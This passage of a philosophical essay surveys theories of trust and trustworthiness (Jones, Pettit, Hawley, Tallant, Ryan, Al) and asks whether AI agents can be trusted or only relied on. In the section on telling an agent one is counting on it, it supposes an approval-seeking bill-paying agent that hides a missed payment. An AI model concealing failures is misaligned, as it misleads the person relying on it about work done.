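Her theory accounts better for secret breaches. The shopkeeper is counting on her assistant whether or not she would ever discover a theft, so if her reliance is his reason not to steal, he has that reason even when he wouldn't be caught. The theory also allows for candour, because "I'm counting on you" states the very reason he acts on. But the shopkeeper must now know something about him, because almost everyone likes to be admired, while fewer people treat a stranger's dependence as a compelling reason to act.

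Jones had a partial answer to this. She thought sympathy makes most people somewhat responsive to others' dependence, so when they fail to respond, the reason is usually competing interests. Many people are "almost trustworthy", and an employer can make them fully trustworthy by removing a conflict of interest. She also wanted trustworthy people to show others what they can be relied on for, since reliability is of little use to those who cannot detect it.

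Jones proposed a compromise on goodwill. On this view, anyone who responds to another person's dependence thereby shows that person some goodwill, and philosophers were wrong to look for a separate feeling behind the response. If Pettit's phrase "well disposed" meant only this, his 1995 definition would need little revision.

Jones did not think trustworthiness was a virtue, because someone who responds to being counted on may well respond to the wrong people. For example, a spy inside a genocidal regime's command has both the regime and the resistance counting on him, and he cannot be trustworthy to one without letting down the other.

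### Trust that builds the trustee

Sometimes people trust someone in order to make them more trustworthy. The philosopher H. J. N. Horsburgh called this therapeutic trust in 1960. The parents in Pope's example, who give money to a child with a poor record, trust their child in this way.

In *On Being Trusted*, Hertzberg discusses a scene from Luis Buñuel's film *Los olvidados* (1950). Pedro, a boy from a brutal street gang in Mexico City, has been sent to a reform school, where the director gives him some money and sends him out alone on an errand. Pedro sets off meaning to come back, but an older member of the gang robs him on the way. The director loses his money, but his trust still had an effect on the boy.

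Hardin would say that the director made a mistake unless he had evidence that Pedro was trustworthy. Jones separated two questions that this judgment treats as one. Trust *fits* its object when the trustee is in fact trustworthy, just as fear fits what is dangerous. Whether someone is *justified* in trusting can also depend on what the trust is likely to bring about. Trust might not have fitted Pedro when the director handed him the money, but the director could still have had good reason to offer it.

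McGeer argued in 2008 that such trust works through hope. The trustor presents the trustee as capable and responsive, and the trustee tries to live up to that picture. She and Pettit developed the idea together in *The Empowering Theory of Trust* (2017). They argue that trusting someone gives him a reason to prove reliable and also helps to sustain and develop his capacity to respond to such reasons. The good opinion of others is therefore no longer the whole explanation of why he proves reliable.

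This partly answers McGeer's own objection to the earlier theory. A director can tell Pedro "I'm trusting you because I think you can become someone people trust" without revealing a motive that needs to be hidden. But the claim about capacity is harder to test than the claim about esteem. If Pedro had returned with the change, he might have grown more responsible, or he might only have wanted to please the director that afternoon. To find out which, one would have to see how he behaved later, with other people and with less at stake for his reputation.

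### Does being trusted make people more reliable?

Bacharach, Guerra and Zizzo (2007), in *The Self-Fulfilling Property of Trust*, tested trust-responsiveness on 80 people in Oxford. Each trustor chose whether to trust a trustee, who chose at the same time whether to cheat if she trusted him. If she trusted him and he didn't cheat, both gained £3. If she trusted him and he cheated, he gained £4.50 and she lost £3. The game had three versions, which differed only in what the players would get if the trustor chose not to trust.

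| Version | Payoff without trust (trustor, trustee) | Trustors who trusted | Trustees who fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratuitous | £0, £3 | 33% | 27% |
| Kind | £0, £0 | 52% | 40% |
| Needy | −£1.50, £0 | 61% | 52% |

Before choosing, each trustor estimated how likely her partner was to honor her trust. Each trustee then saw the average estimate of the *other* trustors in the session and guessed his own partner's estimate. The researchers did not show him her actual estimate, because a trustor who knew he would see it could have exaggerated her confidence to influence him.

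Trustees who thought that the trustor expected more of them were more likely to prove reliable. Among those who guessed that she gave them less than a 10 per cent chance of proving reliable, 12 per cent did so, compared with more than three quarters of those who guessed above 70 per cent. The link held in all three versions and was strongest in the needy one, where the trustor would lose money by withholding trust. This suggests that trustees respond more to expectations when they feel some sympathy for the person who holds them.

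A correlation between guesses and behaviour does not prove that the guesses caused the behaviour. Someone who has already decided to be honest may assume that others expect honesty. The experimenters showed trustees the average figure to give their guesses some independent basis, and the guesses correlated moderately with it (0.47). Later experiments had conflicting results. Reuben, Sapienza and Zingales (2009), in *Is Mistrust Self-Fulfilling?*, found that people act untrustworthily when they see that others expect little of them. In *Testing Guilt Aversion* (2010), Tore Ellingsen and colleagues told players what their partners expected and found almost no relation between those expectations and how generously the players behaved.

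Even the favourable results give Pettit's explanation only weak support. In the Oxford experiment, screens separated the players, and they did not learn each other's choices between rounds, so a trustee had very little prospect of winning anyone's esteem. Bacharach and colleagues distinguished a trustee's wish not to disappoint his partner's hopes of money from his wish not to disappoint her view of him as a person. Pettit's theory concerns the second. Reuben and colleagues interpreted their result as guilt, which a person can feel without an audience. Both experiments fit Jones's theory at least as well as Pettit's.

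### Does control make people less reliable?

Kosfeld and Falk (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, studied the opposite signal. In their game an agent starts with 120 points and a principal with none, and every point the agent gives up is worth two to the principal. The principal first chooses whether to leave the agent free or force him to give a minimum amount. A selfish agent would give nothing if left free, so a purely self-interested principal should always impose the minimum.

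Most agents gave less when the principal controlled them. With a minimum of 5 points, they gave about 25 on average if left free and about 12 if controlled. With a minimum of 10, the averages were 23 and 17.5. Only a minimum of 20 benefited the principal, raising the average from about 17 to about 25. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they saw control as a sign of distrust. Pettit's theory would predict something like this, since a principal who imposes a minimum withdraws the good opinion the agent might have wanted to keep.

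The effect may not be large or general. Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the versions with low and medium control three times, with 364 participants. Their results largely conflicted with the originals, and the hidden costs they found were mostly small. When these costs are small, the principal does better by imposing the minimum, and the two parties settle into a relationship with little trust. The principal in these games sets a minimum but does not watch the agent work, so the experiments bear only indirectly on monitoring. They give some reason to expect that visible distrust will lower people's effort in certain settings, but no good basis for estimating how much.

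### Telling an agent that one is counting on it

The woman who lets an AI agent pay her bills could tell the agent that she is counting on it. She would trust it in Pettit's sense only if she expected this message to give it a further reason to pay on time. Pepijn Al, whose argument is discussed in a later section, denies that AI systems can respond to trust.

If the agent can respond, it matters what it responds to. Developers might build people's good opinion into the reward that shapes it, but the example of the assistant in the shop shows the danger. An agent that had learned to seek approval could keep it by paying the bill or by hiding a missed payment. The person relying on it would do better with an agent of the kind Jones described, which gives weight to her dependence even when she will never check. The test that Jones used to rule out fear would help to distinguish the two kinds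 of agent, provided that the agent being tested had reason to think a missed payment would go unnoticed.

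## Hawley from 2014: trust and commitments

Hardin, Pettit and Jones all look for something in the trustee, such as an interest, a desire for esteem or a readiness to respond to others, that explains why she does what she is trusted to do. The philosopher Katherine Hawley thought that trust depends instead on what the trustee is committed to doing. She set out this view in a 2014 article, *Trust, Distrust and Commitment*, and developed it in a 2019 book. She started from a gap in two theories that, like hers, do not tie trust to a particular motive.

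### Holton and Walker

Holton based his 1994 theory of trust on the participant stance, an idea he took from the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who contrasted it with treating people as objects to be managed. In one of Holton's examples, a student in a drama class closes his eyes and lets himself fall, relying on his classmates to catch him. He may have no settled belief that they will, but he can decide to trust them, and he will feel betrayed if they step aside, as he would not if a chair broke under him. On this theory, a confidence trickster doesn't trust his victim, because he treats her as an instrument and isn't disposed to feel betrayed when she sees through him.

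According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jones objected that a readiness to feel betrayed does not tell us when the feeling is justified. For example, if the classmate who should have caught the student fainted, the student would not be justified in resenting anyone.

Margaret Urban Walker developed Holton's idea in a 2006 book about recovery from wrongdoing. According to Wilburn's (2007) review, also titled *Moral Repair*, she held that trust links reliance with responsibility because it includes a normative expectation as well as a prediction. A teacher who predicts that some pupils will cheat in an exam can still normatively expect them not to, meaning that she will hold it against them if they do. For Walker, a normative expectation can amount to trust when it is also hopeful. She placed few limits on the trustee's motives, which could include pride in one's role and even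 fear of penalties.

Neither theory explains when such expectations are appropriate. Hawley (2015), in *Featured Philosop-her*, gives the example of someone who trusts a colleague to remind her when a meeting is, and feels cross when no reminder comes. She treats the colleague as a responsible person and has a normative expectation of her, so she seems to meet both Holton's and Walker's conditions for trust. But she is at fault, because the colleague never had any obligation to remind her.

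### The commitment account

Hawley's answer was that the expectation is appropriate when the other person has a commitment. Her definitions of trust and distrust have the same first half:

- A trusts B to do X when A believes that B has a commitment to do X, and relies on B to meet it.
- A distrusts B to do X when A believes that B has a commitment to do X, and does not rely on B to meet it.

If A doesn't believe that B has a commitment to do something, A neither trusts nor distrusts B to do it, however confidently A predicts what B will do. Hawley used Holton's notion of reliance, which allows A to rely on B despite having doubts, but not while firmly believing that B will fail.

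Another of her examples shows what the commitment adds to Holton's theory. She imagines that her partner has come to rely on her to make dinner every night. He treats her as a person, and it would be natural for him to thank her. But she has never committed to cooking every night, and she does not want him to trust or distrust her about it. If she works late one evening and he goes hungry, she has not betrayed him. D'Cruz's *Trust and Distrust* (2020) describes a similar person, who enjoys bringing snacks to staff meetings. She would rather her colleagues did not count on the snacks, but she would be hurt if they thought her untrustworthy about them.

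### The argument from distrust

Hawley used distrust, which philosophers had mostly treated as an afterthought, to test theories of trust. She does not rely on her colleagues to buy her champagne next Friday, but it would be insulting to say that she distrusts them to do so. If they surprised her with a bottle, she would have nothing to apologise for, whereas people who discover that they have wrongly distrusted someone owe an apology. Distrust is therefore more than not relying on someone, just as trust is more than relying on them, and Hawley wanted one theory to explain both differences.

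This is hard to do with the goodwill view or Hardin's theory. The obvious way to extend them is to define distrust as non-reliance plus a low opinion of the other person's motives. But someone who lies and cheats to get what she wants deserves distrust even if she bears nobody ill will. Hawley also imagined an honourable opponent who campaigns to have her sent to prison. The opponent bears Hawley ill will and will certainly not look after her interests, but campaigns openly and honestly, so Hawley need not distrust her. This fits the commitment account, because the opponent never undertook to help Hawley and keeps her commitment to be honest.

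Baier could answer part of this argument. Her definition mentions ill will and also a lack of goodwill, and a liar who is indifferent to the people she deceives has too little goodwill towards them. The honest opponent is harder for Baier to explain, because this person has very little goodwill towards Hawley.

In 2017, Domenicucci and Holton questioned the form of Hawley's definition, pointing out that nobody speaks of distrusting a person *to do* something. People simply distrust the person. D'Cruz thinks there is something right about this, because distrust spreads more easily than trust. A homeowner who suspects that an electrician does not know the limits of his skill will also hesitate to believe him about plumbing. Hawley's definition concerns a single broken or doubtful commitment and leaves out this tendency to spread, although a theory could add it without changing what distrust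 is about.

### What counts as a commitment

Hawley did not define commitment, but she was clear that it is not a state of mind. As Lewendon-Evans explains in *How To Be Trustworthy*, a 2020 review of her book, a man who accepts a party invitation and then can't be bothered to leave the house still has the commitment he made by accepting. His friend can fairly be annoyed when he doesn't turn up.

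Hawley uses "commitment" to cover more than promises. Commitments can be weighty or trivial, and some are unwelcome. People acquire many of them without saying anything, through their jobs, through convention, or by letting others form expectations without correcting them. The University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* explains that it would be correct to feel betrayed if a best friend failed to show up in a crisis, even if that friend had never promised to help.

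The commitment need not be to the trustor. Suppose a teenager promises to stay until the end of a party and drive her friend home. The friend's father hears of this and drinks several glasses of wine, so he can no longer drive to fetch his daughter himself. Hawley held that the father trusts the teenager to keep her promise, although she made it to someone else and may not know that he is relying on it. This could not be trust on Pettit's theory, which requires the trustor to believe that the trustee is aware of being relied on.

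Hawley's notion of commitment is broad, but it does not cover everything a person ought to do. Hawley imagined two armed strangers who meet in a Wild West desert where everyone knows that no rules hold. Each has a moral obligation not to shoot the other, but neither has promised anything, even implicitly. If one of them shoots, he shows many vices, but not untrustworthiness.

### Why motive drops out

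On this account, a person is trustworthy in some respect if she acts in accordance with her commitments in that respect, "regardless of motive". The trustor does not have to think that she will act because of the commitment. Suppose a nurse gives a patient his medicine on time every night because she is afraid of the ward sister. She has a commitment to give it and she does, so the patient can trust her, in the full sense, to do so. If she missed a dose through laziness, he could complain that she had let him down. Kant's neighbours could not make that complaint if he missed his daily walk, because he had no commitment to take it.

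Hawley's account implies, awkwardly, that Kelsall's Charlie is trustworthy about John's secret, because he promised to keep it and does, even though his only motive is to win a rich man's favour. Hawley can soften this by pointing out that friendship brings commitments too. If Charlie has let John think of him as a friend while caring only for his money, he may be failing in one of those commitments, and John has a reason to feel hurt that is unrelated to the secret.

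Motive also still matters as evidence. The patient who learns why the nurse is punctual should worry about the nights when the ward sister is away. On Hawley's theory, his worry is whether the nurse will meet her commitment, but to estimate how likely that is, he has to ask the questions about incentives and character that Hardin and Pettit asked.

### Taking on commitments with care

Hawley (2019), in *How to be trustworthy*, described trustworthiness as avoiding unfulfilled commitments. A person can do this by meeting her existing commitments and by not taking on new ones she will be unable to meet. Good intentions do not guarantee that she will avoid taking on too much. Hawley counted as untrustworthy both the "terribly nice person" who cannot refuse a request and so misses deadlines, and the person who overrates his skills. She thought many people are untrustworthy in these ways far more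 often than through deliberate dishonesty.

The number of commitments matters as well as their difficulty. Someone could become more trustworthy, in Hawley's sense, just by making fewer promises. If she has a 95 per cent chance of keeping each promise, independently of the others, she has about a 36 per cent chance of keeping all of them if she makes twenty (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36) and about a 77 per cent chance if she makes five.

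Following this advice too strictly leads to a different vice, over-caution. An over-cautious person only offers to *try* to meet the deadline, and volunteers no information for fear of being wrong. Such people rarely break their word, but they are of little use to anyone. Hawley accepted that trustworthiness, considered narrowly, discourages people from making new commitments and can make them ungenerous. She also pointed out that poverty, ill health and lack of power make it harder to keep commitments, often in ways that others cannot see. A mother with no savings may miss a shift because her car broke down, and her manager may conclude that she is unreliable.

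Hawley extended the theory to speech, arguing that anyone who asserts something promises to speak truthfully and, by the same act, keeps or breaks that promise. A man who confidently gives a stranger the wrong directions has been untrustworthy, even if he believed what he said, because he committed himself to more than he knew.

D'Cruz tests the link between trust and competence with an example in which a newly qualified lawyer begs to represent his uncle in a difficult case. The uncle does not doubt his nephew's dedication but declines because he thinks him too inexperienced. D'Cruz finds it unclear whether this is distrust. It looks like distrust if the uncle thinks a lawyer ought to know his own limits. Hawley can explain why, since offering to take on a commitment that one is not competent to meet is itself untrustworthy.

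### Betrayal without a broken commitment

In *Matters of Trust as Matters of Attachment Security* (2020), Kirton argues that people can feel betrayed even when they know that nobody has broken a commitment. His main case comes from Judith Herman's *Trauma and Recovery*. A destroyer reached the crew of a sunken navy ship after they had spent about twelve hours in the water. The rescuers followed procedure and took the officers first, although the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats. The enlisted men clinging to a raft waited another six or seven hours, and some drowned. One survivor found his own side's disregard for his life more traumatic than the enemy attack, even though he understood the procedure and the rescuers had followed it. In Kirton's other case, a couple agree that their relationship is casual and that both may see other people, but one may still feel betrayed when the other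 does.

A defender of Hawley might say that the veteran wrongly believed the navy had committed to rescuing him, but Kirton replies that the veteran had no illusions about the navy's commitments. The defender might instead say that the navy had an implicit commitment to him. Kirton finds this ad hoc and thinks the explicit procedure would have cancelled any such commitment. He dismisses this reply too quickly in the veteran's case. A rule about whom to rescue first does not permit rescuers to leave everyone else in the water for hours, and a navy surely has some commitment to keep its sailors alive. The reply works less well for the couple, who expressly ruled out the commitment.

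One could also accept that the jealous partner feels betrayed but deny that anyone betrayed him. Kirton objects that this leaves the feeling unexplained. His own explanation is that people need secure attachments to one another and to a group, and feel betrayed by conduct that shows how little they matter. He thinks this need also helps make commitments binding. If a colleague promises someone a copy of his self-produced album that she has no interest in hearing, the promise does not really bind him.

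Hawley wanted to know when trust is appropriate and what it takes to deserve it. A theory of that should let us call the jealous partner's trust misplaced, even though Kirton may well be right about the feeling. The difference between feeling betrayed and having trusted appropriately matters for machines too, because a person who has grown attached to a chatbot might feel betrayed by it whether or not it ever had a commitment to her.

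### Commitment without trust or distrust

Other critics describe people who fit Hawley's definitions but do not seem to trust or distrust anyone. One is a confidence trickster who gets his victim to promise him $1,000 to release an imaginary inheritance, and then relies on her to send it. Hawley replied that the trickster knows his victim has no genuine commitment, because he obtained her promise by fraud, and that he relies only on her mistaken belief that she has one.

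In *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, Tallant (2017) describes a shopper called Hilary who knows that an online retailer has promised to deliver in time for Christmas, and who thinks well of its staff. She buys the present from a local shop because it is cheaper there and she likes to support local businesses. Hilary believes that the retailer has a commitment but does not rely on it, so Hawley's definition implies that she distrusts the retailer, when she plainly does not. In another of his cases, a woman about to go on holiday turns down a reliable friend's offer to water her plants. She gives the job to someone else, who has been having personal problems and would benefit from a reason to get out of the house.

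Hawley could reply that nobody has a commitment here. The retailer promised to deliver what people order, and Hilary ordered nothing, while the friend's offer lapsed when the woman refused it. But this reply does not apply to every case. Suppose a man has promised to ring a traveller at six to wake her for a flight, and she has been awake since four. He is still committed to ringing her, and she no longer relies on him to do it, but she does not distrust him.

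Tallant proposes two changes that deal with all of these cases. First, A distrusts B only if A declines to rely on B *because* she doubts whether he can be relied on. Second, A can trust B without relying on him, provided she believes that she could rely on him if she called on him to act. Hawley's theory can adopt both changes without losing anything important.

The patch doesn't help with D'Cruz's financier, who buys insurance that pays out when borrowers default on their loans. He believes they have a commitment to repay, and he doesn't rely on them to do so because he expects them to default. He distrusts them by either definition, but he hopes to profit from their failure. D'Cruz suggests that distrust may be a defensive response to someone as a threat, and the borrowers are no threat to the financier. This case is a less clear counterexample than Hilary's shopping. A borrower who had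 never missed a payment, and who learned that he had bet against her, might well ask why he didn't trust her to pay.

### Commitments or obligations?

Tallant (2022), in *Trusting What Ought to Happen*, proposed replacing commitments altogether. On his new account, A trusts B to do X when A believes that B ought to do X and would do it if called upon. The "ought" can be moral, as when B has promised, or predictive, as when someone says that a ladder ought to take her weight. Tallant considers it an advantage that one definition covers trust in both people and ladders. Hawley's account cannot cover both because objects make no commitments.

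Tallant supports the change with three further cases. In one, Elizabeth has ordered food for an important dinner and then learns that the company has a dire record. She now firmly believes that the food will be late, but she has no time to make other plans. Tallant argues that she still relies on the company and believes that it has a commitment, so Hawley must say that she still trusts it. But he overlooks a condition he quotes himself, that relying on someone is incompatible with believing outright that they will fail. By that standard, Elizabeth no longer relies on the company and only hopes that the food will arrive on time.

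In his second case, a gambler bets his last money on Ash, a rank outsider who has sincerely declared that he is there to win the race. Nobody would say the gambler trusts Ash to win. But Ash has expressed determination, which is not a commitment in Hawley's sense, and he will owe nobody an apology if he comes last.

The remaining case is harder for Hawley. A detective learns that Smith has agreed to rob a shop for the crime boss who is blackmailing him, and she plans a sting around the robbery. Smith backs out, and the operation fails. The detective relied on his agreement, but he did not betray her. It would not help Hawley to say that a blackmailed man has no genuine commitment, as she did of the trickster's victim, because the case works just as well with a willing accomplice. Hawley also can't say that the agreement was with someone else, because she counted the father at home with his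 wine as trusting the teenage driver. The father, however, thinks the driver should keep her promise and would blame her if she didn't, whereas the detective does not think Smith should rob the shop. Adding Walker's normative expectation as a separate condition would give the right answer in both cases, but Hawley would then have to give up the claim that believing someone has a commitment is enough to supply that expectation.

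Tallant's alternative has problems of its own. He replies to Hawley's Wild West example that a traveller might trust the stranger not to shoot, whether or not that trust would be appropriate. That is true, but the example is also about what untrustworthiness is. If breaking any moral obligation showed untrustworthiness, a mugger would betray the trust of a victim he had never met. Tallant's account of distrust also requires uncertainty. It implies that a man who is sure a murderer will lie about her crime does not distrust her, though many people would say he distrusts her completely.

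The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a more general worry about the breadth of Hawley's notion of commitment. If a commitment can be implicit or unwelcome, knowing that someone has one tells us little about what she will do. Hawley could answer that a commitment only makes trust and distrust possible, and that the choice between them depends on other evidence. But the breadth also makes it hard to say who has a commitment. If Hawley had cooked dinner every night for ten years without complaint, her partner might reasonably think she had committed to it. She acknowledged in 2019 that people are often uncertain about how they become committed, and had suggested earlier that distrust can grow out of mismatched expectations, perhaps between people from different cultures. Critics can fairly ask for some sign of a commitment other than someone feeling let down.

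### What must something be like to have a commitment?

By Hawley's standard, the agent that pays a woman's bills doesn't need goodwill, a stake in the relationship or a wish for her good opinion to be trustworthy, but something has to give it a commitment to pay. A shelf has no commitment to hold up books, so it can be relied on but not trusted. According to *Trusting groups* (2023), Hawley doubted that even groups of people could be trusted rather than just relied on.

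One way to acquire a commitment is to promise. A language model can easily produce the sentence "I'll pay the electricity bill on Thursday", but producing the sentence is not enough to make a promise. When an answering machine plays "I'll call you back", any promise is made by the machine's owner. On the accounts of promising that Kirton draws on, both parties must recognise that one wants the thing done and that the other is encouraging her to believe he will do it. The agent would therefore have to understand what the woman wants and intend her to rely on its words. It would also need a realistic idea of what it will be able to do on Thursday. If it agreed to every request without checking that it would still have access to her account, it would have the same fault as Hawley's terribly nice person. If assertions are promises to speak truthfully, the same conditions apply when it reports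 that it has paid.

Occupying a role seems to demand less, because people take on its commitments without having to state them. The agent does a clerk's work, so perhaps it has a clerk's commitments. But an alarm clock also does a job, and it differs from a clerk, who knows what the job involves, can turn it down, and has to answer for mistakes. Philosophers who base an AI's commitments on contracts or on its function have to decide which of these differences matter.

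Other people can also assign someone a commitment. An eldest daughter may find that her family and local custom have made her responsible for an ageing parent, though she never agreed to it. A society might likewise decide to treat AI agents as committed to the tasks it gives them. The trustor's wishes alone would not be enough, since Hawley's partner could not commit her to cooking by counting on her. Custom alone cannot be enough either, because people could then assign commitments to alarm clocks, and trust would no longer differ from reliance. The daughter can understand what her family expects, argue with them about it, and accept blame if she neglects her parent. Unlike clocks, today's AI agents can describe what a user expects and dispute it, but it is much less clear that they can be to blame.

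## First verdicts on machines, 2010 to 2023: trust or only reliance

In *Can We Make Sense of the Notion of Trustworthy Technology?* (2010), Philip Nickel, Maarten Franssen and Peter Kroes asked whether machines could deserve trust. They sorted theories of trust into two groups. Rational-choice theories treat trust as a sensible bet on what something will do, so trusting a thing is in principle no different from judging it reliable. Other theories hold that trusting someone involves attributing particular motives to them. They found that the theories about motives did not straightforwardly fit even the most promising candidates, which were intelligent systems that interact with users and large systems that combine people with machines. They concluded that any usable notion of trustworthy technology would have to differ considerably from the one people apply to each other.

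Nickel (2011) went further in *Trust in Technological Systems*, arguing that people's attitude to technology includes more than an estimate of its reliability. Engineers define reliability as the probability that an item will do its job without failing, under stated conditions and for a stated time. A driver whose car won't start may be angry with the car. If she had only judged that it would probably start, she would have no reason for anger, because improbable things sometimes happen. A gambler who bets on heads shouldn't be angry with a coin that lands tails, but he might fairly be annoyed with a coin that a vending machine won't take, since coins are supposed to work in vending machines. Nickel called this attitude entitlement. The driver thinks the car ought to start because that is what it is for, and she need not think it has a moral duty to.

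The driver's anger is at least partly at the car itself, because she relies on the car to start. The manufacturer's employees built it, but they do not fire the ignition when she turns the key. Nickel's entitlement resembles the predictive "ought" that Tallant later applied to ladders, and it is weaker than a commitment in Hawley's sense. Nickel set out to show that people have this attitude, not that it is ultimately legitimate, and he left open whether a car can deserve it.

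### The European guidelines

The question became practical when regulators adopted the word "trustworthy". In June 2018, the European Commission set up an independent group of experts on AI and asked it for ethics guidelines and policy recommendations (Smuha 2019, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). The group published a draft that December, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final version, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (European Commission 2019), in April 2019. The group defined AI as trustworthy if it obeys the law, respects ethical principles and is robust, both technically and in its social setting.

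None of these conditions mentions a motive, but the group seems to have meant "trustworthy" as more than a loose label for AI that is safe and legal to use. Ryan (2020) points out in *In AI We Trust* that the group applied the word to the technology itself, as well as to the organisations behind it and the wider systems it belongs to, while acknowledging that people do not usually call machines trustworthy.

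One of the group's members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, called the idea "conceptual nonsense" because "only humans can be trustworthy (or untrustworthy)". Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) explain in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* that, on Metzinger's view, neither "trustworthy" nor "untrustworthy" applies to AI, just as colour words do not apply to numbers. If he was right, the Commission's proposed AI Act, which built on the guidelines, rested on a confused idea.

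### Ryan's argument

Mark Ryan, a philosopher then working in Stockholm, gave the objection its fullest form. His argument runs as follows:

1. When A trusts B to do X, A is confident that B will do it, believes that B is competent to do it, and is vulnerable if B does not. All of this can hold when B is an AI system.
2. Trust also brings the possibility of betrayal and not only of disappointment. Whether a failure is a betrayal depends on B's motives.
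3. On *affective* accounts, such as those of Baier and the early Jones, B must act from goodwill and be moved by A's trust. AI feels nothing, so nothing matters to it and trust cannot move it.
4. On *normative* accounts, B must understand what A expects of it and be an appropriate target of blame if it falls short. AI cannot be responsible for what it does.
5. On *rational* accounts, B's motive is irrelevant and trust is a prediction based on past performance. AI can satisfy these accounts, but they leave out betrayal, so they describe reliance and not trust.
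6. AI can therefore be reliable but not trustworthy.

Ryan supports the second step with examples of everyday failures. When a lift breaks down or a dog left alone tears up the couch, the owner is disappointed but not betrayed. He also discusses philosopher Herman Tavani's story about a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur called Johnny. In the story, Tavani orders Johnny to drive through a red light to get his wife to hospital, but Johnny refuses because its job is to protect the passengers. Tavani feels let down, but he admits that accusing Johnny of betrayal would be unfair because its programming left it no alternative.

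Ryan is largely concerned with responsibility, and fears that calling AI trustworthy would help companies evade it. Some philosophers argue that nobody can fairly be held responsible for a system that learns, because nobody controls it well enough. Ryan replies that a carmaker whose self-driving car crashes cannot use the car's autonomy as an excuse.

This is a good reason to be careful with the word, but it does not show that AI cannot be responsible. When a nurse gives a patient the wrong medicine, the hospital may have to pay compensation and the nurse may still be to blame. Similarly, a developer could be fully liable for an AI system's mistakes even if the system were also responsible for them. Ryan's fourth step therefore depends on the claim that AI lacks what responsibility requires. That is plausible for a system that detects insurance fraud, but Ryan spends more time on why companies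 should not escape blame than on what responsibility requires.

Ryan argues similarly against Tavani and Jeff Buechner, who claim that people can trust a whole network of humans and machines, such as the one behind an eBay auction. They compare it to an airline, which a passenger can resent for bad service without resenting any particular employee. Ryan answers that the example counts against them, because it shows that we trust the organisation and not its parts. But passengers can trust both an airline and its pilots while only relying on its seat belts, so the example doesn't settle whether people trust the software in a network or only rely on it.

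### Where Hardin, Pettit and Hawley fit

Ryan says his three categories cover the dominant accounts of trust. He cites Hardin's 2002 book only for the point that a trustor has confidence in the trustee, and does not cite Pettit or Hawley.

Hardin fits none of Ryan's categories. He regarded trust as an expectation based on evidence, which resembles Ryan's rational account, but he required the evidence to show that the trustee has the right motive. Zanotti and colleagues therefore class him with the theorists of motive, and a survey by Durán and Pozzi (2025), *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, lists him among those who add an "extra factor" to reliance. He does not fit the affective category either, since Ryan excludes trustees who act for their own benefit. Ryan's main example against rational accounts is an employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears the law. Hardin could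 agree that they should not trust him, because he acts out of that fear and has no interest in keeping his relationship with them.

Pettit's theory requires the trustee to be moved by the trustor's reliance, which Ryan counts as part of the affective account of trust, but a desire for the trustor's good opinion is enough to move him. If wanting esteem requires feeling, Ryan's claim that AI feels nothing would rule out this desire in AI. The claim has less force under Jones's 2012 theory, on which a trustworthy party treats someone's dependence as a compelling reason to act. To apply it there, Ryan would have to show that responding to a reason requires feeling.

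Hawley's theory is a normative account, but it doesn't quite fit Ryan's description of such accounts. Ryan says that the trustee has a commitment to its relationship with the trustor, whereas Hawley's teenage driver may not know that her friend's father is relying on her. Still, Ryan's point about blame is a serious challenge to extending Hawley's theory to machines. If a system can never be to blame for breaking a commitment, it is doubtful that it has one. Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp later tried to avoid this problem by grounding an AI's obligations in its function.

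Ryan may well have been right about the systems he discussed. A fraud detector has no interests of its own, does not notice that anyone is relying on it, and has made no commitments. But these facts are separate, and one could be false of a different kind of system while the others remained true.

### Al's argument from the purpose of trust

In *(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023), Pepijn Al reached the same verdict as Ryan by asking what people use trust for. He draws on Jones and the philosopher Thomas Simpson, who both explain trust by the need it meets. Depending on others makes people vulnerable, and trust reduces the danger because, as Jones argued, other people can respond to being counted on. When a man trusts a friend with a secret, he lets her know that he is counting on her. If she is trustworthy, this gives her an extra reason to keep quiet, which makes him less vulnerable.

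Trusting a machine does not have this effect. In *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, a blog post about the article, Al observes that YouTube's algorithm will not recommend better videos to someone because she trusts it, and that blaming Google Maps for a wrong turn will not improve its directions. Al concludes that we should rely on such systems and trust only the people who develop and use them, who can respond to trust and blame.

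Al's article also answers three objections: that some people experience trust towards AI, that we already trust animals and institutions, and that it is a mistake to judge a new kind of relationship by the standards of human ones. Al replies that the purpose of trust gives us a reason to keep the human standard, and that some animals and institutions meet it. A trustworthy dog responds to its owner's trust, whereas a parrot that talks on command does not. Ryan, by contrast, used a dog as an example of something that can only disappoint. Al's standard is in one way easier to meet than Ryan's, because a dog can care a good deal about what its owner expects even though it is not responsible for its actions as an adult is.

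Al's standard is also stricter in that a hospital whose staff are indifferent to their patients' trust cannot be trustworthy, even if it delivers perfect care. Hawley would count the hospital as trustworthy if it met its commitments. She also allowed for trust that the trustee never hears of, which cannot protect anyone by influencing the trustee. Al's argument is therefore most convincing to those who already accept a responsiveness theory. Someone who accepts Hawley's theory would need a different reason to deny that AI can be trustworthy.

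### From route planners to language models

Ryan and Al both limited their claims to narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks. Ryan's examples include self-driving cars and programs that predict disease, while Al's are Netflix, Google Maps, YouTube and a tool that corrects writing. Al's article appeared in a February 2023 journal issue, about two months after ChatGPT's public release.

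A route planner cannot detect whether someone trusts it. It takes in a starting point, a destination and traffic data, so it suggests the same route to a confident driver and a suspicious one. YouTube's algorithm responds to how much people use it, because it learns from what they watch, but it does not respond to their trust. A viewer who doubted every recommendation but watched the same videos in the same way would give it the same data.

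A language model differs in this respect because its input includes whatever the user writes. If a woman tells her bill-paying agent that she will lose her flat unless the rent arrives on Friday, her dependence can affect what the agent does next. Whether it improves the agent's behaviour is an empirical question that neither Ryan's argument nor Al's can settle. Researchers have since begun to test it, as a later section describes.

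The tests need careful design, because a model might work harder after any urgent-sounding message. To show that it responds to being counted on, researchers would have to compare her message with an equally urgent one that doesn't mention anyone depending on the model. Even a clear difference in effort would satisfy Al's condition more easily than Ryan's, since Al asks whether trust motivates the system and Ryan also asks whether the system feels anything.

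### Separating trust in AI from trust in people

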